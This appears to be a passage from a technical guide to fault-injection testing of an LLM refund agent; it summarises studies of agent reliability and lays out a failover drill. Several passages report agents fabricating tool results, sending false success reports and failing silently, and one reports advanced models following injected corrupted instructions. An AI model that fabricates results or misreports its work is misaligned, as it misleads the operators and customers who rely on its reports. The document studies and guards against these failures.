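The refund agent now has a second route to its model, a substitute model from another provider and a saved record of every payment. Much of the code behind these safeguards runs only during a failure, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed until the first real outage. Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds. Engineers used it on processors and memory long before language models existed. Chaos engineering applies the same idea to large systems in everyday use. Netflix later popularised it with a program that shut down the company's own servers at random.

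### How an experiment works

For the invented retailer, a chaos experiment might go like this:

1. Define normal behaviour in numbers. The agent settles at least 95% of test claims correctly within five minutes and pays none of them twice.
2. Predict the effect of one fault. If the main model API rejects every call, the gateway will switch to another cloud within ten seconds, and the other figures won't change.
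3. Limit whom the fault can affect. The team starts with a copy of the system and invented customers.
4. Inject the fault and change nothing else.
5. Compare the result with the prediction and with a run that had no fault.
6. Repair whatever went wrong, then repeat the experiment.

An agent can also pass a test because the fault never happened. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, 55 of the 450 runs that should have included a fault had none, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs raised the measured quality loss from 60% to 67%. The team should therefore check the log to confirm that the fault occurred before trusting a good result.

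One test run is not enough, because a model's output varies. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten would succeed in eight independent runs in a row only 43% of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents that succeeded on 60% of single attempts could be consistent across several attempts on as few as 25% of tasks.

### Where to inject a fault

The usual method is to put a small program called a proxy between two components. The proxy passes messages along unchanged until the team sets it to delay, alter or drop some of them.

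| Place | Faults worth injecting | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Codes 429, 500 and 404; no response; an answer cut off halfway | Retries, the switch to a substitute, checks on the format of outputs |
| Tool call | An error, a long delay, an empty or incomplete result | Whether the agent retries, stops or invents a result |
| Message between agents | Loss, delay, a repeated message, a missing part | Whether the receiving agent notices |
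| Data store | A failed save, an outdated copy, a renamed field | Checkpoints and protection against paying twice |

The length of a fault matters as much as its type. AgentChaos, a testing tool that alters the replies of model APIs, can make one call fail, make every call fail, make 30% of calls fail at random, or make three calls fail before service recovers. In the last case, the refund agent's gateway would use up its three attempts and switch to the other cloud just as the first one recovered. The switch would do no harm, but a team that saw nothing else might think the outage had lasted longer.

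*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records each model call, tool call and message in a trace, and can inject a fault at the same points. The tool labels the affected step in the trace, so a developer can compare a normal run with a faulty one and see where they diverge.

The experiment covered 30 programming tasks, with five runs of each task per condition. In a simple system of two agents, delaying one model call by a second lengthened the whole run by about a second. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents write software together, runs with the same delay took an average of 48 seconds longer, and runs with a one-second delay to a message between agents took an average of 59 seconds longer. The median increases were much smaller, at about 14 and 7 seconds. Since a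 delay doesn't change any text, much of the extra time may be ordinary variation in how long the agents' discussions last. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would measure that variation.

### When retries help

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well agents recover from failed tools. Gupta's results, among the most encouraging, come from 1,280 runs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The runs used two models and two kinds of agent, one that works step by step and one that also reviews its own failures. Ordinary code checked the final state of each task, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed flight.

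When about one in six tool calls had a fault, the step-by-step agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the self-reviewing agents from 35 of 52. Gupta also tested some faults separately, with 80 runs each. Agents completed 99% of the runs with timeouts and 94% of the runs with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the difference is only four runs and could be due to chance.

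By contrast, in the study of MCP faults, the average quality score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The main reason is probably how long the faults lasted. At least half of Gupta's faults were timeouts and rate limits that a retry could clear. The MCP study based its mix of faults on 57,240 discussions in 1,774 public code repositories for MCP connectors. Of the failures there, 91% were permanent, meaning they lasted until somebody repaired them, so retrying couldn't help. The mix is also harsher than everyday use, because developers seldom report errors that go away by themselves.

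In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) separately tested brief faults, which affected one call to a tool, and lasting faults, which affected every call. They gave nine models 400 tasks with simulated tools, then made one tool return either an obvious error or a plausible but wrong result, such as a negative stock count. If a lasting fault left no other way to reach the goal, the correct response was to stop. In half the runs, the prompt warned that tools might fail. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed.

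| Model | No fault | Error, one call | Error, every call | Wrong result, one call | Wrong result, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | 76 | 76 | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with warning | 69 | 65 | 43 | 43 | 34 |

With the warning, Claude did as well after a brief error as with no fault, so it evidently could retry but often didn't without the warning. The warning helped less when the tool stayed broken.

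Agents in another experiment retried too readily. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that an agent's first action after a failed tool call was to call the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Retrying was the right response to some faults but not others. A hint about failures also helped considerably in this experiment, and the paper concludes that agents have more trouble diagnosing a fault than recovering from it. *Bench2Robust* (2026) built tasks that required agents to retry, switch to an equivalent tool or recognize that nothing would work. Tool failures lowered the results in 69 of 70 comparisons, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

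The refund agent can avoid part of this problem, because its gateway already uses the error code to determine whether to retry a model call. The retailer could use ordinary code to apply the same rule to tool calls. The model would then need to handle only the failures that no error code identifies.

### Whether larger models cope better

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults: Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance* compared two open-weight models from the same family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran 25 tasks in three harnesses, three times under each of three conditions: no proxy, a proxy that did nothing, and a proxy that injected faults. That makes 1,350 runs across both models.

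With faults injected, the larger model completed 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. There was also no detectable difference in the share of its fault-free quality score that each model kept, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest advantage for either. Because the two models scored similarly without faults, the experiment provides little evidence about models that differ greatly in ability.

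Zhu and colleagues did find that fault tolerance improved with model size, but 3.66 times more slowly than success on ordinary tasks. The two results are compatible. A larger model may finish more tasks under faults because it finishes more in general, while still losing the same share of them to faults. The strongest model on ordinary tasks may also be a poor choice for an unreliable environment. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks when nothing failed, at 77%, but averaged only 22% under faults. GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 31%.

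*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems and found that advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts because they followed instructions more strictly. One of the injected faults was an added instruction to accept everything a particular agent said as true.

Price is also a poor guide to reliability. In Gupta's tests, GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was no more reliable. Both models are now old, but the retailer can easily compare its main model with a cheaper one in the same way.

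### Failures that nobody reports

In the MCP study, agents completed more than 90% of their runs under faults, but their average score fell by 60%, so a monitor that only counted completed runs would have missed most of the decline.

The largest of these experiments tested faults in the messages that agents send each other. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 tests on 100 tasks, including web shopping, software repair and office work, using three models and three arrangements of agents. Of the 15,882 runs in the main set that received a fault, 80.2% failed.

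Zhou and colleagues then examined 8,335 failures for which they had full records of detection. About a fifth (20.7%) were silent, meaning that nothing signalled a problem when the fault occurred. The proportion depended heavily on the fault:

- 76.2% when part of a message was missing
- 26.3% when its content was wrong
- none when an agent's final evidence never arrived or missed its deadline

An incomplete message can be harder to notice than a missing one because it can still look normal. In one run, an agent accepted a report that was missing three required pieces of evidence.

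The same kinds of fault were the worst in other experiments. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups, which passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly but only 48% of those in which it returned poor data. In tests with AgentChaos, cut-off model outputs did the most harm, and attempts to diagnose them succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) measured a narrower kind of silent failure, in which an agent confidently states a result it never obtained. This happened in 6% to 26% of runs with faults, and in up to 38% when a tool returned partial data. When a tool refused outright, the agent usually reported the failure honestly. These rates aren't directly comparable with Zhou's, where silent failures make up 15.6% of the faulty runs with full records, because Zhou and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the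 required evidence is missing.

Checks outside the agent can reduce these failures. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* added a second model that compared the agent's claims with the tools' outputs, which reduced fabrication and increased correct recovery. In a study cited in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), software attached a note to each faulty tool result, stating what was wrong and which other tools were available. On the tasks by Zhu and colleagues, these notes raised the success rate across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%.

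Resending lost messages doesn't correct messages that contain wrong information. In a smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues, resending messages and removing duplicates fixed 68% of 106 failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the other 32%, and neither method fixed any failure that the other fixed. For the refund agent, the evidence check could be a few lines of code that reject an order record with no price or delivery date.

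### How the arrangement of agents matters

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, one agent gathered evidence and another made the final decision. When the evidence could travel by only one route, about 3% of runs with faults succeeded. Adding a direct link between the two agents raised the success rate to 53%. Adding the link rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

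The test design favours the extra link because the link carried a copy of the evidence made before the proxy altered the message. When the fault occurred before the copy was made, the link made almost no difference. When Zhou and colleagues let the fault reach every route, none of the 18 runs succeeded. Two model providers that share a data centre have the same common-cause problem.

AgentChaos tested five agent systems with four models. On one set of programming tasks, a system that passes work through a fixed series of steps lost 46 to 49 percentage points under faults, depending on the model. Three systems whose agents debate, converse or revise their work lost 15 to 24 points. AgentChaos states that the systems rank in the same order with all four models, but its own table contradicts this. The fixed series is always the most fragile, but the debating system is the second most fragile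 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least fragile with GPT-5.2. Jia and colleagues similarly found that systems that loop back and check their work withstood more than 40% of the faults that made linear ones collapse.

The harness may matter too. In the MCP study, agents in the LangChain harness lost less quality than agents in the other two harnesses. But they also encountered fewer faults, 2.3 per run compared with 8.6 in one of the other harnesses, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from better error handling.

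### A failover drill for the refund agent

Benchmarks can help engineers choose which faults to test, but they can't show whether one company's gateway has the right key for its backup. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least once a month, with written criteria for the expected fallback, the acceptable loss of service and the recovery time. Engineers call the exercise a game day if people take part. According to tianpan.co's *Game Days for Agents* (2026), the team should respond with its usual staff, dashboards and procedures.

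The example retailer first builds a copy of its agent that uses a test mailbox, a database of fictional customers and the payments company's test mode, which records refunds without moving money. It puts one proxy in front of the model APIs and another in front of the mail connector. It also prepares 80 test claims, 60 that the agent should pay and 20 that it should refuse.

| Round | What the team blocks | What should happen |
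|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The results become the standard for the other rounds |
| 2 | The main model API, with error 503 | Each task continues on the same model through another cloud |
| 3 | The main model API, with no response at all | The same, but more slowly |
| 4 | Both routes to the main model | Tasks pause until the head of customer service moves new cases to the other provider's model |
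| 5 | The mail connector | Refunds go ahead for emails already read, and replies wait |
| 6 | Every model and the mail connector | Everything pauses, and staff take over some cases |

In rounds 2, 3, 4 and 6, the block has to interrupt tasks partway through. Each payable refund needs four model calls, so the proxy stops 15 of the 60 payable claims before the first call, 15 before the second, and so on. When the proxy stops them, half of the 60 have already been paid. In round 4, the unpaid claims restart on the substitute, and ordinary code closes the paid ones from the saved records. The 20 claims that the agent should refuse arrive after the block, so round 4 also tests the substitute's judgement.

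In round 5, the agent has read 40 emails before the connector fails, and 40 more arrive afterwards. For the first half hour, the proxy returns errors. Then it returns an empty mailbox, which should set off the alert that fires after an hour without requests.

Round 6 combines the two failures. While everything is down, staff settle ten unpaid claims by hand. The team restores the connector 20 minutes before the models, so that new emails arrive with no model to read them. The agent must then work through the backlog without exceeding its rate limit or repeating the ten refunds staff have already paid. Its idempotency keys won't prevent repeat refunds, because the staff's payments didn't use them, so the harness has to look for an existing refund under the order number.

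| What to record | Where to find it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | The harness's database and the list of claims | Every claim ends as paid, refused or passed to staff |
| Duplicate payments | The payments company's test records | None |
| Time to switch | The gateway's log | 10 seconds in round 2, 150 seconds in round 3, 75 minutes in round 4 |
| Answer quality | The known correct decisions | At most two more errors than in round 1, and no additional fraudulent claim approved |
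| False reports of success | The agent's reports, compared with payment and mail records | None |
| Time to recover | The queue of unfinished cases | Two hours after the team removes the block |

The retailer chose the marks itself, but some follow from its settings. The gateway makes up to three attempts, waiting up to 40 seconds for each and up to three seconds between them, so it can take about two minutes to give up on an API that doesn't respond. In round 4, the head of customer service has an hour to decide and the engineers have 15 minutes to make the change.

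Testers can't rely on the agent's own account to determine whether it succeeded. If the agent states in its final report that a customer has been told about a refund, but the reply is still waiting to be sent, the report is false even though the money is on its way.

The four rounds with a model block interrupt 120 refunds after payment. Even if none of them leads to a duplicate payment, the true rate of duplicates could be as high as 2.5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 such refunds. The retailer can run these overnight without staff, and the model calls cost about 1.5 cents per refund.

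One person has the authority to stop the drill and does so if:

- a message or payment reaches a real customer
- the proxy fails to remove a fault within a minute
- a real outage begins, or the team is needed elsewhere
- spending on model calls exceeds $50
- a duplicate payment appears, in which case the team saves the logs and repairs the cause before continuing

The team should record when it injected each fault, because identifying a fault from its symptoms is difficult. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested language models on traces that each contained one of ten types of fault, and the best model named the correct type first in only 24.8% of cases.

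After the copy has passed twice, the retailer can repeat rounds 2 and 5 on the live system, using ten orders placed by employees and a $200 limit on refunds. It can also run the automated rounds before each new release. AWS recommends blocking any release that handles failures worse than the last one, and adding new scenarios based on real incidents each quarter.

### Table-top exercises for everything else

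The drill takes an afternoon, whereas the Microsoft email outage of November 2026 lasted almost 24 hours. Over a day, access tokens and idempotency keys expire, shifts end and customers start to telephone. The team can test expiry by shortening the life of a key in the copy, but it can't easily rehearse working through the night. A table-top exercise takes less effort and can find these gaps. The people who would respond sit together while an organiser reads out the events of an invented emergency in stages, each covering a few hours of the emergency. At each stage they explain what they would do, whom they would call and which document they would use, and somebody writes down every answer that relies on an unchecked assumption.

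For the long outage, the organiser might announce that email has been down for six hours, then 14, then 26. The participants have to decide who answers the telephone at night and how to recognise customers who have asked twice.

The retailer can't easily test an overloaded substitute, because its 80 claims are a tiny load for a large provider and deliberately overloading the provider would harm other customers. The proxy can instead imitate an overload by rejecting some calls with code 429. If the substitute accepts only ten of the usual 27 refunds an hour, the other 17 need about 1.7 hours of work every hour, so two employees have to stop their normal work. The group can use the exercise to decide who they are and which refunds they handle first.

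A drill also cannot uncover causes that suppliers share, because the proxy blocks only what the team tells it to block. Round 6 tests the response to a joint failure but doesn't measure how likely one is. In the exercise, the backup provider could start failing 20 minutes after the main one, with no explanation on either status page. Participants mark on the dependency map which alternatives would survive if the cause were a shared cloud region, a content delivery network or an urgent security fix. Wherever they have to guess, they write down a question for the supplier.

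The proxy can simulate a provider withdrawing access by returning a 401 or a 404, which tests whether the gateway avoids useless retries. It can't simulate the following two weeks of appeals, contracts and higher bills. The exercise for this case starts at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon, when the provider has closed the retailer's account and the head of customer service is on holiday. Her deputy has to find the latest export of prompts and past claims, order the switch and tell the staff what to do on Monday.

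People tend to describe what the plan requires, which may not be what they could do, so the organiser should choose a few answers and test them the same day. For example, the deputy can try to log in to the backup provider's account, somebody can ring the payments company's emergency number, and an employee who has never settled a refund by hand can try to settle five test refunds.
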